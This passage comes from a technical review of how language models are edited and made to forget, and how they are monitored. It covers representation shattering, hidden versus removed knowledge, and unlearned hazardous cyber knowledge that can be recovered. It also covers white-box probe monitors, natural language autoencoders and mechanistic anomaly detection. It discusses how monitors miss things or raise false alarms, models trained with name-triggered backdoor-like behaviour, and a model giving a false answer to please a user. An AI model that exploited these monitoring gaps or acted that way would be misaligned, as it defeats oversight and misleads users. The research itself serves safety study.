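Nishi and colleagues investigated whether this damage comes from how a model arranges related things. They trained a two-layer transformer on made-up facts about 2,048 entities in three circular orders, for example that one entity is two places clockwise from another. Each order had eight such relations, so moving an entity in one relation should also change the other seven.

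The model could infer relations that it had seen only indirectly in training, and its activations for the entities formed rings that matched the circular orders. The researchers then used ROME to change single facts. An edit that moved an answer by one place reduced accuracy on other facts by about 2 percentage points, compared with about 67 points for two places and about 75 for four. Even correcting a fact that the model had learned wrongly reduced accuracy by about 22 points on average.

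They measured the distortion by comparing the distances between all pairs of entities before and after the edit:

$$R = \frac{\lVert D_{\text{after}} - D_{\text{before}}\rVert_F}{\lVert D_{\text{before}}\rVert_F}$$

Here *D* is the table of distances, and the double bars mean the square root of the sum of its squared entries. *R* rose from 1.8 for one-place edits to about 22 for two-place edits. Across the corrective edits, it accounted for about 90% of the variation in lost accuracy. To move one entity, the edit breaks the ring that the others depend on, which Nishi and colleagues call representation shattering.

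A two-layer model has little room to absorb an edit, so these figures probably overstate the damage to a large model. But the researchers found a similar pattern in Llama 3 8B Instruct, where the months of the year form a ring. They used MEMIT to make 36 false edits about which month comes eight, nine or ten months after another. The further the false answers were from the truth, the more distorted the ring became and the lower the model scored on a reasoning test. This suggests that an edit moving the Eiffel Tower to Lyon might do less damage than one moving it to Rome, though nobody has tested that.

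### A theoretical limit on weight editing

Ren and colleagues argue that weight edits are risky for a geometric reason. Across many inputs, a layer's activations vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. If $\sigma_k$ is the singular value for direction *k* over *n* inputs, the typical size of the activations in that direction is $\sigma_k/\sqrt{n}$. An edit that changes the activations by $c_k$ in that direction therefore has a relative effect of

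$$R_k = \frac{\sqrt{n}\,|c_k|}{\sigma_k}$$

At layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the largest singular value was about 505 and the smallest 0.00012. Relative to normal activity, a change of a given size is therefore about 4 million times larger in the weakest direction than in the strongest. If successive edits push in the same direction, their combined effect grows in proportion to the number of edits.

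The argument assumes that some directions are this weak, that each edit is small enough for a linear approximation, and that the directions stay roughly fixed over a short series of edits. Ren and colleagues found that the last assumption fails quickly for the weak directions, which matter most here. They think this makes the real damage worse than the formula predicts.

The theorem puts no lower bound on the harm an edit does. It follows almost directly from the definition of relative change, and even a huge relative change is harmless if later layers don't use that direction. As evidence that the distortion matters, Ren and colleagues report that it correlated strongly with lower edit success for MEMIT (−0.96) and ROME (−0.86). But distortion and edit success could both worsen simply because edits accumulate, and for AlphaEdit the correlation was weak and not statistically significant.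 Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that the strong directions deserve more attention, although they studied directions in the weights, not the activations. Ren and colleagues describe their theory as a hypothesis that experiments could refute.

Their experiments are stronger evidence against current editors than the theory is. On mathematical reasoning tests, ROME lowered a DeepSeek reasoning model's scores by an average of 2.7 points after 10 edits, and to almost zero after 100. AlphaEdit left these scores nearly unchanged after 100 edits, so not every weight edit destroys reasoning. But AlphaEdit did poorly when the new knowledge was an event that changed several facts at once.

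### Would well-separated components avoid the limit?

The formula applies to any change in activations, however an editor makes it. Suppose an engineer changes a subcomponent's write direction from *u* to *u′*. If $e_k$ is a weak direction of length 1, the change along it for input *x* is

$$c_k = (v\cdot x)\;e_k\cdot(u'-u)$$

The change is zero when the input has no component along the subcomponent's read direction $v$, so with perfect separation the limit would matter only for inputs that the engineer means to affect. In practice, read directions overlap slightly. If an unrelated input gives a $v\cdot x$ of 0.01, the second factor is 0.1 and the typical activity in that direction is 0.0001, the change is ten times the normal size. Whether this is harmful depends on the later layers, so an engineer would have to measure the effect on predictions. When Vigouroux and Sharkey erased "np" or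 "pd" from a small model, predictions on other text hardly changed, so large relative distortions either didn't occur there or had little effect on predictions.

That was one small change to one model, and it would be harder to stop thousands of edits from interfering with one another. Edits can't interfere if each one's read direction is perpendicular to the inputs that the others use. But the second MLP matrix in Llama 3 8B takes input from 14,336 neurons, so at most 14,336 directions can be perpendicular to one another, and the model already uses many of them. SCAN maintained its scores over 3,000 edits, but it doesn't change the weights, so its results don't show whether thousands of weight edits would interfere.

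Nishi and colleagues attribute the damage to the entangled way in which models store facts, which suggests that better-separated components would reduce it. But some of the entanglement is useful. The ring of months lets a model work out relations it was never taught, and an edit that contradicts the ring must either distort it or create an exception to it. A component that held only the sentence "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" would be easy to change safely, but changing it might not affect answers about the Iron Lady or landmarks in Rome. Separation helps an edit leave unrelated facts unchanged, but updating every consequence of the edited fact depends on mechanisms that many facts share. The ideal component to edit would supply the tower's city by every route the model uses to recall it, and the shared mechanisms would then use its output as normal. Given the evidence on lookup stages and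 chained questions, it is uncertain whether such a component exists for most facts.

### Putting the fact in the prompt instead

The main alternative is to leave the model unchanged and put the new fact in the prompt when it is needed. The simplest version puts the right fact in every prompt, but this assumes someone already knows which fact each question requires. *Benchmarking and Rethinking Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (He, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses a more realistic version called selective contextual reasoning (SCR), which adds a stored fact to the prompt only when a search finds one relevant to the question. SCR is the retrieval method that beat every weight editor in Ren and colleagues' tests.

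Ren and colleagues found that the DeepSeek reasoning model answered 45.3% of portability questions correctly after sequential edits with SCR, compared with 7.6% with AlphaEdit. On unrelated questions, it scored 15.5% with SCR, the same as the unedited model, and 8.0% with AlphaEdit. Largely the same team developed SCR and ran both comparisons, but SCR's advantage is easy to explain. SCR puts the edit in the prompt as a sentence, so the model can reason from it as it does from any other text, and removing the sentence undoes the edit completely.

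Retrieval can also miss the consequences of a new fact, because a question may depend on the fact without mentioning it. A search for "the most famous tower built by Gustave Eiffel's company" has to find a note about the Eiffel Tower, and questions that require longer chains of facts are harder. MeLLo, a retrieval method for multi-hop questions, scored only 16.1% on LLaMA3-8B-Instruct in Yao and colleagues' tests, well below CaKE. Unlike a weight edit, retrieval also delays every answer.

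Editing a model could make it less reliable at using retrieved documents. Anand gave models a correct document, an outdated one and a deliberately misleading one for each question, none of them about an edited fact. The unedited Qwen model answered 59.2% of the questions correctly. Its accuracy fell to 45.4% after 1,000 MEMIT edits and to 47.1% after 1,000 edits with a cautious LoRA, although the LoRA left its MMLU score unchanged. A company that edits a model and also gives it search results would need to test how well the edited model chooses between sources.

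For facts that change often, external memory is the better default. Changing weights makes more sense for a small, stable set of corrections that the model uses constantly, especially where the extra delay of external memory is a problem or where the developer doesn't control the prompt, as with a model that people download and run themselves. For those corrections, Liu and colleagues' results support keeping the original weights and a record of every edit, so that the developer can solve for all the edits together at each update. Removing dangerous knowledge also requires changing the model itself, because external memory leaves the weights unchanged.

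## Knowledge removed and knowledge hidden

A model whose weights have been changed so that it stops giving an answer may still contain the knowledge. Deeb and Roger, who tested unlearning methods in 2024, distinguished between removing information from the weights and making it harder to access. The same distinction applies to edits. If a model has been edited to place Paris in Italy, its weights may no longer supply "France", or they may still supply it but the edit outweighs it.

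Suppose three routes through a model each add 2 to the score of "France". One engineer leaves the routes alone and adds 8 to the score of "Italy", while another removes the routes and adds the same 8. Both models now answer "Italy". If an unusual context halves the effect of the addition, the first model goes back to "France", by 6 to 4, while the second still answers "Italy".

| Model and prompt | Score of "France" | Score of "Italy" | Probability of "Italy" |
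| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old fact hidden, ordinary prompt | 6 | 8 | 88% |
| Old fact hidden, unusual context | 6 | 4 | 12% |
| Old fact removed, ordinary prompt | 0 | 8 | over 99.9% |
| Old fact removed, unusual context | 0 | 4 | 98% |

A fact has been removed from a model if, whatever the prompt, the model does no better on questions about the fact than a model that never learned it. The fact is hidden if the weights still supply the answer but something else keeps it out of the model's output. Hiding is a side effect of training or editing, and doesn't mean that the model is pretending.

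### What a low test score leaves open

On a test with four options, a score near 25% is consistent with a model that never learned the answers, one that always picks option A, or one that computes the right answer but can no longer convert it into a choice of letter. A score far below 25% would be evidence of knowledge, because a model can consistently avoid the right answer only if it can identify it.

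A better test compares the model with one that never saw the material. The TOFU benchmark makes this possible by using fictional authors, so researchers can train a second model on everything except the authors to be forgotten. The Forget Quality score measures how similarly the two models behave on questions about those authors, with 1 as the best result.

Even this score can be misleading. In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) applied four unlearning methods to Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, then asked questions designed to elicit the forgotten answers about authors. NPO and SimNPO train the model to avoid those answers, AltPO also rewards plausible alternatives, and RMU scrambles activations.

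| Method | Forget Quality | Responses judged to leak the answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3% |
| No unlearning | – | 87.5% |

The work was a collaboration between the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft. Microsoft Research's post *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (30 November 2026) describes it as showing a gap between knowledge looking forgotten and resisting recovery. The 84.3% in the summary of eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026) is the figure for RMU, which also had the weakest forgetting score of the four methods.

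The gap is probably real, but the percentages are uncertain. They come from asking one small model 40 questions about two authors. A judge model rated how much of the true answer each response revealed, from 0 to 1, and anything above 0.2 counted as a leak. A person checked ten responses and agreed with the judge on seven. In two of the other three, the judge had counted a plausible but false answer as a leak. A model with no knowledge of these authors would also produce plausible false answers, so its leak rate would be a more informative baseline than the 87.5%.

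Plain translations of the questions into seven languages produced leaks in only 2.95% of cases. Leaks were measured by word overlap with a reference answer, which may miss correct answers in other scripts, but the result suggests that ordinary questions can fail to reveal hidden knowledge even in a new language.

### Edited models that go back to the old answer

Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, call an edit superficial if the model gives the new answer to a plain prompt but returns to the old one in certain contexts. In their example, an edit changes the US president from Joe Biden to Donald Trump. The edited LLaMA3-8B-Instruct completes "The President of the United States is" with Trump, but reverts to Biden if a question about whether Joe Biden is the president comes first.

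They tested seven editors with three kinds of opening text that all refer to the old answer. In the CounterFact results below, each range runs from the least to the most effective kind of opening. Without an opening, at least 98% of these edits succeeded.

| Editor | Reverts, LLaMA3-8B-Instruct | Reverts, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Reverts, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ROME | 38–62% | 53–64% | 49–68% |
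| MEMIT | 37–53% | 31–37% | 66–79% |
| AlphaEdit | 35–73% | 41–54% | 55–73% |

These rates overstate how often edits revert in general, by an unknown amount, because Xie and colleagues kept only cases in which a model edited with ROME, MEMIT or a third editor, MEND, had already reverted. They did not use AlphaEdit to select cases, but edits made with it still reverted about as often as the others, which suggests that some facts tend to come back whichever editor changed them.

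To find the cause, the researchers copied activations from a run with the opening text into a run without it, which made a difference in two places. At the last token of the subject, in the earlier layers, the opening text weakened the new answer, though the old answer still ranked below it. At the end of the prompt, in the later layers, the old answer overtook the new one because a few attention heads were writing the old answer into the residual stream. ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit change only MLP matrices, so they leave these heads unchanged.

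Silencing the heads in a ROME-edited LLaMA3-8B-Instruct lowered the old answer's average probability from 57.2% to 35.6% and raised the new answer's from 16.5% to 20.7%. The old answer was still more likely, so these heads account for only part of the reversion.

Xie and colleagues then split each head's output matrix by singular value decomposition. For an input *x*, the head's output is

$$z = \sum_i \sigma_i\,(v_i^\top x)\,u_i$$

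where $v_i$ is a direction that the matrix reads from, $u_i$ the matching direction it writes to, and $\sigma_i$ the size of that piece. They picked the tenth of the write directions that contributed most to the old answer. In one head of layer 31, the combination of these directions had the old answer among its top five tokens in 73.5% of cases, and the new answer in 1.5%. Switching off the selected directions cut the old answer's probability from 61.4% to 48.6%.

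Xie and colleagues take this to mean that the heads and directions hold the original knowledge, but copying is a simpler explanation. The opening text refers to the old answer, so a head that copies names from earlier in the prompt would produce much the same results even if the weights had lost the fact entirely. Opening with a different wrong answer would help separate copying from recall. Copying is a less obvious explanation for a smaller experiment on unlearning, in which the prompts didn't have to name the answer. Xie and colleagues collected 50 cases in which an unlearned Llama 3.2 3B refused a question but could still be made to answer it. Later attention heads were again active, and switching off a tenth of their write directions lowered the answer's probability from 54.0% to 29.0%.

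Whether knowledge has been removed or only hidden matters a great deal for claims about what the weights contain. It hardly matters to someone who only wants an up-to-date model, because real documents often mention outdated facts and the model will repeat them.

### Inside models trained to forget

Shone and Dunlap examined public models that other researchers had trained to forget WMDP-cyber, the cybersecurity part of the WMDP questions. They compared each neuron with the same neuron before unlearning and concluded that most of the methods they tested appear to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it.

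The most specific figures come from a report on a Chinese news site, 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026). It says the study covered 23 models and scored them in two ways on the 1,987 questions. In the usual method, the model picks a letter from A to D, and the accuracy of some models fell close to 25%. The other method drops the letters and compares the probabilities the model gives to the text of each answer. By this measure, 14 of the 23 models still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning.

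That agrees with the study's own summary, although the summary counts methods and the press report counts models, several of which may come from one method. The figure may be too high, because some right answers may be easy to spot from their wording alone, so even a model with no knowledge of cybersecurity would rank some of them first. It may also be too low, because 凤凰网 describes models that missed the halfway mark but whose knowledge largely returned, so not all of the other nine models are cases of removal.

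The neurons point to two patterns of concealment:

- **Disruption on the topic.** Text about cybersecurity acts as a trigger that throws the model's internal computation into disorder, while other text passes normally. Shone and Dunlap compare this to a backdoor, a hidden response that training ties to a particular cue. The methods that look most successful on the usual test work this way.
- **Blocking near the output.** The right answer seems to form partway through the layers, and the last layers push it down. This was the pattern for NPO, SimNPO, TAR and gradient ascent, which trains a model to predict the forgotten text badly. A group of neurons that are active on all kinds of text became 3 to 50 times as active as before, and with TAR up to hundreds of times.

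These patterns help explain why the usual scores mislead. Disruption ruins the model's answers on the exact text used in the test, and blocking changes the output, which is all the test measures. NPO and SimNPO also leaked heavily in Gupta and colleagues' experiment, as one would expect if they mostly block answers near the output, though that experiment used different models and a different subject.

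Unlearning can hide some of a model's knowledge and remove some of it. An earlier analysis, *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, divides RMU's effect into a shallow part, which floods the residual stream with junk, and a deeper part, which leaves some knowledge inaccessible even without the junk. Labeling a whole model's knowledge "hidden" or "removed" can therefore be too coarse, and a careful study would report the share in each state.

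Another kind of internal evidence needs neither neurons nor a copy of the model from before unlearning. Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Ignorance*, take a question about a subject, replace the name with an anonymous one, and subtract the second question's activations from the first's. What remains should reflect what the name means to the model. If the model knows the subject, the differences from many questions should point roughly the same way. If it doesn't, they should scatter. One of their measures averages the differences in batches, scales each average to length 1, and takes the mean squared distance between pairs. For two such directions at an angle θ, this is

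$$\lVert d_a - d_b\rVert^2 = 2 - 2\cos\theta$$

which is 0 if they coincide and 2 if they are perpendicular.

In all ten models tested, questions about Harry Potter scattered less than questions about TOFU's invented authors, by an average of 1.2 on this scale. Gradient ascent on LLaMA-3-8B then reduced the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones to zero but barely changed this measure. The model's activations still looked like those of a model that had not forgotten, even though its outputs suggested that it had.

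However, scatter is an unreliable measure of safety. Across 44 or 45 unlearning runs, more scatter was associated with less recoverable knowledge in one kind of test (a correlation of −0.51), but related measures of scatter were associated with more recoverable knowledge in two others (0.45 and 0.48). The method also works on whole subjects, so it might show that a model still knows about Paris, but not whether it still knows which country Paris is in.

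### Checking an edit with a decomposition

None of this required the change to have been made using components. Shone and Dunlap examined models that others had fine-tuned in ordinary ways, and used neurons only to inspect them. A decomposition into subcomponents could be used in the same way to inspect an edited fact. Suppose an engineer has used ROME, which alters one MLP matrix, to make a model place Paris in Italy. A decomposition of the original model still describes all the other matrices, since they are unchanged, so the engineer can look at what their subcomponents do when the edited model answers "Italy".

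| Subcomponents that supplied "France" | Most likely reading |
| --- | --- |
| Still active and still writing towards "France" | the edit outweighs the old fact |
| Present in the weights but inactive | the edit has cut a route to them, and another prompt may reach them |
| Gone from the weights | this route no longer exists, though others may |

A monitor that looked only at activations would confuse the last two cases, so the check has to include the weights as well.

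Such a check is more convincing when the decomposition had no part in the edit. An engineer who deletes every component labelled "France" and then finds no such components has learned nothing new, because the decomposition will still miss anything it missed before the edit. Guo and colleagues faced a version of this problem when they used probes both to choose the layers for mechanistic unlearning and to test the result. VPD's subcomponents also don't fully reproduce even a very small model, so the fact could survive in whatever they leave out. A second decomposition, trained from a different starting point or on the edited weights, would be a fairer test.

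### What would count as proof

A single answer can show that a fact was hidden rather than removed, if the model couldn't have guessed the answer or read it in the prompt. Failing to find a fact doesn't prove that it was removed, because the attempt may just have been poor.

Redundancy makes such failures likely. 凤凰网 reports that Shone and Dunlap tested 18 facts, and that erasing 15 of them required changing between 44 and 273 neurons per fact. Suppose a fact has five independent routes and a search has a 90% chance of finding each one. The chance of finding all five is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, so deleting everything the search found would leave a working route about 41% of the time. Vigouroux and Sharkey cleanly ablated the completions "np" and "pd", but they could test only a small fraction of the subcomponents for hidden copies.

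A model can also lose a fact but keep related knowledge. When the researchers changed the neurons involved in recalling who wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, the model named Jorge Luis Borges instead of Gabriel García Márquez. The answer was wrong but consistent with the remaining clues, which suggested a famous Latin American writer. If the missing fact were less obscure, the remaining clues could be enough for the model to infer it.

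Even perfect removal of hazardous knowledge might not prevent misuse. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2025) warns that models may combine seemingly harmless information for harmful purposes. In its discussion of GRAM, an experimental method for controlling access to capabilities with both good and bad uses, Anthropic says some of these capabilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate them cleanly. If so, filtering the subject out of the training data would have the same problem.

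The natural standard for removal is a model trained from scratch without the material. An edited model should match it on every test of its outputs and internals, including how much new information it needs to relearn the fact. TOFU makes this comparison possible by using invented subjects. For real knowledge, as Peleg and colleagues point out, training the comparison model is prohibitively expensive, and without it a researcher can't directly observe what a model knows.

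Running the same test on the comparison model, which never had the knowledge, would also show how much of the result comes from the test itself. Feng, Xu and colleagues object in *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive* that some evaluations put substantial new information into the model, and so may teach the answer they appear to recover. Deeb and Roger guarded against this by scoring only facts that nobody could guess from the information their test supplied.

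Until such comparisons are practical, the strongest available case that knowledge has been removed combines several kinds of evidence that fail in different ways: answers scored by more than one method, internal measures, a decomposition that the editor didn't use, and a serious attempt by someone else to find the fact. How much of this evidence a developer needs depends on who can access the weights. If users can reach the model only through the company's own interface, hidden knowledge may be an acceptable risk as long as other safeguards are used to monitor requests. Once the weights are public, anyone can alter the model, and knowledge that training only hid may come back.

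## How a monitor reads a model's components

When a company serves a model through its own interface, it can check every request and intervene before the model answers. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes white-box monitors that screen requests to Google's Gemini models for those that would help with a cyberattack. Such requests closely resemble ordinary questions from network defenders, so small choices in the monitor's design can determine whether it is usable.

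### From activations to an alarm

A white-box monitor works in five steps:

1. Its designers choose what to read. Kramár and colleagues read the residual stream at one layer near the middle of the model. A monitor built on components would read neurons, features or subcomponents instead.
2. The monitor gives each token a score. The simplest score is $s_j = w\cdot x_j$, where $x_j$ is the activation vector at token *j* and *w* is a set of weights learned from labelled examples.
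3. It combines the token scores into one score for the whole conversation.
4. It compares that score with a threshold.
5. If the score is above the threshold, the system blocks the answer, orders a closer check or takes some other action.

A simple probe adds almost no compute because it uses activations the model already computes. Having a second model of similar ability read every exchange could double the compute needed.

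The third step is difficult because the harmful part of a long conversation may be very short. For example, in a 1,000-token conversation, ordinary tokens might score −1 and harmful ones 5.

| Way of combining the scores | Ten harmful tokens in a row | One stray token that scores 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean of all tokens | −0.94 | −0.99 |
| Highest single token | 5 | 5 |
| Highest moving average, with half the weight on the newest token | 4.99 | 2 |
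| Highest mean over any ten tokens in a row | 5 | −0.4 |

With a threshold of 3, the mean misses the harmful passage, and the highest single-token score also flags the stray token. The other two methods get both cases right. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones. They designed new probes that use the highest token scores, or the highest weighted average over ten tokens.

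They set the threshold on separate data, choosing the value that minimised a weighted sum of missed attacks and false alarms. False alarms on ordinary traffic carried the most weight. One of their systems has two thresholds. It passes requests that score below the lower one and treats those that score above the upper one as harmful. A language model reads and judges the rest, which made up fewer than 10% of requests.

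### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose that a model handles a million exchanges, of which 100 are harmful. A monitor catches 90% of the harmful ones and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of the rest. That gives 90 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so the share of alarms that are true is

$$\frac{90}{90 + 1{,}000} \approx 8\%$$

A reviewer would see about eleven false alarms for every true one, even though the monitor is right about 99.9% of harmless exchanges. Catching all 100 harmful exchanges would raise the share of alarms that are true to only 9%. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 0.1% to 0.01% would raise it to 47%.

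A second check helps for the same reason. If it confirms 90% of the true alarms and only 2% of the false ones, 81 true alarms and 20 false ones remain, so 80% of the alarms are true. But the whole system then catches 81% of harmful exchanges instead of 90%. The calculation assumes that the second check isn't misled by the same exchanges as the first, which is one reason to pair a monitor of activations with one that reads the text.

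Watching more components makes false alarms harder to avoid. If a monitor watches 100 components, and each independently raises a false alarm on 0.1% of harmless exchanges, nearly 10% of harmless exchanges will trigger at least one false alarm.

### Probes and monitors of named components

Training a probe requires labelled examples but no decomposition of the model. The direction *w* that the probe learns may mix many mechanisms, and its score does not show what it has detected.

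A named-component monitor watches neurons, features or subcomponents that people or programs have chosen by their descriptions. It can work without examples of the harmful behaviour if a component with the right description exists and the description is accurate. If the description is inaccurate, the monitor can raise false alarms. For example, a monitor for German text that watched the subcomponent labelled as German would also raise alarms on Italian.

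With subcomponents, the designer also has to decide what "active" means. Bushnaq and colleagues use two measures. One is causal importance, the prediction of whether the output depends on the subcomponent. The other is the subcomponent's activation,

$$a_c = \lVert u_c\rVert\,(v_c\cdot x)$$

which measures how much the subcomponent adds to its matrix's output. The two can disagree, because later parts of the model may suppress what the subcomponent adds.

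The disagreement between activation and causal importance could itself be useful to a monitor. If a model recalls "France" but later layers push the answer to "Italy", a subcomponent for France might have a high activation and a low causal importance. A monitor that read only importance could miss the suppressed fact. But a high activation is weak evidence by itself, because mechanisms share dimensions and many subcomponents pick up a little of one another's input. Activation also takes much less compute to read, at one dot product per subcomponent, while causal importance requires running a second network. For the small model that VPD decomposed, that network was larger than the model itself.

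### Describing an activation in words

Another approach is to have a language model describe the activation directly. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool from Anthropic that does this. Somewhat like a sparse autoencoder, it compresses an activation and then rebuilds it, but the compressed form is a short English text instead of a list of features.

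The tool has two modules, and both start as copies of the model under study. The activation verbalizer receives one activation vector, inserted into a fixed prompt where a token's embedding would normally go, and writes a description of it. The activation reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one the activation came from. It estimates the original vector from the description, without access to the text the model was processing.

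In the first of two training stages, Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and summarizes what a language model would probably need to track to predict the next token. The verbalizer learns to write these summaries from the activations at the ends of the snippets, and the reconstructor learns to predict the activations from the summaries. Skipping this stage made training unstable and the descriptions nonsensical.

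In the second stage nobody supplies descriptions. The verbalizer writes its own, the reconstructor turns each one back into a vector, and the verbalizer gets a higher reward the closer that vector is to the original. Reinforcement learning then makes well-rewarded descriptions more likely, while ordinary supervised training improves the reconstructor. A KL penalty helps to keep the descriptions readable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure success as

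$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2}$$

where *h* is the original activation, $\hat h$ the reconstruction and $\bar h$ the average activation. Guessing the average every time gives 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1. The first stage reaches 0.3 to 0.4 and the second 0.6 to 0.8. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders*, a plainer account of the method, adds that the descriptions become more informative as the reconstructions improve.

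The reward does not require a description to be true, so the two modules could in principle learn a private code that only looks like English. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French made the reconstructions only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

Many specific claims are still false. For a passage about Korea's Joseon dynasty, one description named a historical source that does not appear in the passage. Claims about a passage's general theme were more reliable than claims about details, and claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more often true. A reader can check such claims against the passage, but cannot use it to check a claim such as that the model suspects a test.

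One way to check a description is to edit it and see whether the model's behaviour changes to match. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet about a carrot, and the description of its activation at the end of the first line mentioned a rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit references to mouse ones and used the reconstructor to turn both versions into vectors. When they added the difference between the vectors to the model's activation, the second line ended in "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

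The tool generates about 500 tokens for each activation it describes, so running it on every token of a transcript becomes impractical beyond about 10,000 tokens. It is better suited to auditing a model before release, or to investigating an alarm from a monitor that uses less compute. It also can't identify which part of an activation led to a description, so engineers can't use it to trace a description to a component.

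### Flagging an unusual mechanism

These monitors all depend on someone knowing roughly what to look for when choosing training examples, picking a component or reading a description. Mechanistic anomaly detection is meant to catch behaviour that nobody has anticipated. Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) set out the idea in 2022 in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. ELK, or eliciting latent knowledge, is the problem of getting a model's answers to reflect what it has inferred.

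In Christiano's example, a model predicts what security cameras will show in a vault that holds a diamond. The owner cares about the diamond, but the cameras would show the same picture if a robber swapped it for a good fake. Suppose the owner has a trusted set of examples in which the diamond appeared on camera because it was really there. The detector treats the mechanism that makes the model predict a visible diamond on those examples as normal. For a new input, it tests whether the same mechanism explains the prediction.

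Looking for unusual processing differs from looking for unusual inputs, since a model can process a strange input in the normal way or a familiar one in a strange way. If a user asks which country Milan is in and the model writes "Italy", it has presumably recalled Italy. If the user asks the same about Paris, and the model recalls France but writes "Italy" because the user seems to want that answer, the question and the word are both ordinary, and only the processing between them is unusual.

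The trusted examples may contain a little unnoticed tampering, so Christiano assumes that bad reasons account for at most a small share ε of them. The detector considers every selection of reasons that explains at least a share 1 − ε of the trusted examples, and it raises an alarm if any such selection fails to explain the new example.

| Reason the diamond appears on camera | Share of trusted cases | Result for a new case with this reason |
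| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody tries to steal it | 70% | no alarm |
| A guard stops the robber | 29.5% | no alarm |
| A robber tampers with the cameras | 0.5% | alarm |

A selection can leave out tampering and still explain 99.5% of the trusted cases, but it must include both of the other reasons to do so. The detector correctly flags tampering without any label for it, but it would also flag a harmless reason that was just as rare.

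ARC regards harmless novelty as the more serious problem. If no trusted case included an attempted theft, a clever new defence would look as suspicious as tampering. A second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond, might help, because a successful defence accounts for both readings by keeping the diamond in place, whereas a robber has to fool each sensor separately. ARC put off most work on this idea until it had a better theory of what counts as an explanation.

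### Listing the active mechanisms

ARC hoped to define a model's reasons through that theory. A more direct approach is to decompose the model and treat the set of active components as the reason for an output.

An anomaly detector depends on good decomposition more than any other monitor does. A named-component monitor needs only the few components it watches to be sound, but an anomaly detector compares whole sets of components, so a fault in any of them can affect it. If one component has two functions, a harmful use of it may resemble the trusted data. If the decomposition has split one mechanism into many narrow features, harmless text will keep activating features that never appeared in the trusted data. However, an anomaly detector doesn't need descriptions of the components.

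A monitor could use VPD's causal importance values to list the subcomponents that are important at each token. In the small model, this list had about 205 entries at a typical token, and the subcomponents showed little sign of feature splitting. A simple detector would record every subcomponent that is ever important on trusted text, then count how many of the important subcomponents at a new token are missing from that record.

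That count would probably miss the Paris case. The model often recalls France and often agrees with users, so only the combination of the two mechanisms would be unusual. Checking combinations is much harder because there are so many. The 9,972 subcomponents in use form about 50 million pairs, and the 205 used at a single token form about 21,000, so rare but harmless pairs could keep appearing even after a large trusted sample.

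Grouping subcomponents that work together would shorten the list. Bushnaq and colleagues developed a method for this but seldom needed it for their own analysis. The method groups subcomponents that tend to be important at the same token, so it could miss a mechanism that reads "Paris" at one token and supplies the country at another. The network that predicts importance may also be least accurate on the unusual inputs that the detector is supposed to catch, because it learns from ordinary text.

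Nobody seems to have built a monitor on parameter components yet, so the design above is untested. Bushnaq and colleagues used their components to analyse and edit a model.

### What anomaly detectors have caught

The nearest experiment used features from a sparse autoencoder. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B to answer correctly when a prompt contained a name from one group, such as Alice, and to follow a faulty rule when it contained a name from another, such as Bob. They trained the detectors on easy questions with names from Alice's group, then tested whether the detectors could separate correct from faulty behaviour on hard questions with new names from both groups. An earlier version used only the names Alice and Bob, so a detector could do well just by detecting that the name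 wasn't Alice.

The results below are AUROC values averaged over tasks. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen anomalous case gets a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen normal one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| What the detector measured | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Distance of the activations from the trusted average | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| How isolated the activations are from nearby trusted ones | 0.85 | 0.76 |
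| How isolated the estimated effects of attention heads on the answer are | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Number of SAE features never active on trusted data | – | 0.74 |

Counting new features worked no better than measuring distances between raw activations, and the two scores had a correlation of 0.99 across tasks and layers. The comparison puts the feature count at a slight disadvantage, because the researchers trained the autoencoder on the original model, before it learned the faulty rules.

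Results also varied greatly between tasks. Detection was close to perfect on much of the arithmetic, but the average detector for Llama scored 0.53 when the task was to judge whether a text was positive or negative, even though the model had learned to behave differently for the two groups of names. Detectors based on estimated effects agreed less with the activation-based ones (a correlation of 0.60), and they sometimes did modestly better than chance where the activation-based ones did not. Causal importance also concerns effects on the output, so it might add information that activations lack, but Johnston and colleagues got no improvement from simply combining the two kinds of detector.

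The strongest results so far come from a method that doesn't decompose the model. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) make many small changes to the weights and record how the model's loss on each input rises and falls. If two inputs rely on the same mechanism, their losses should change in similar ways. The table gives invented changes in loss for three inputs.

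| Change to the weights | Trusted input | New input, same mechanism | New input, different mechanism |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | +2 | +1 | +1 |
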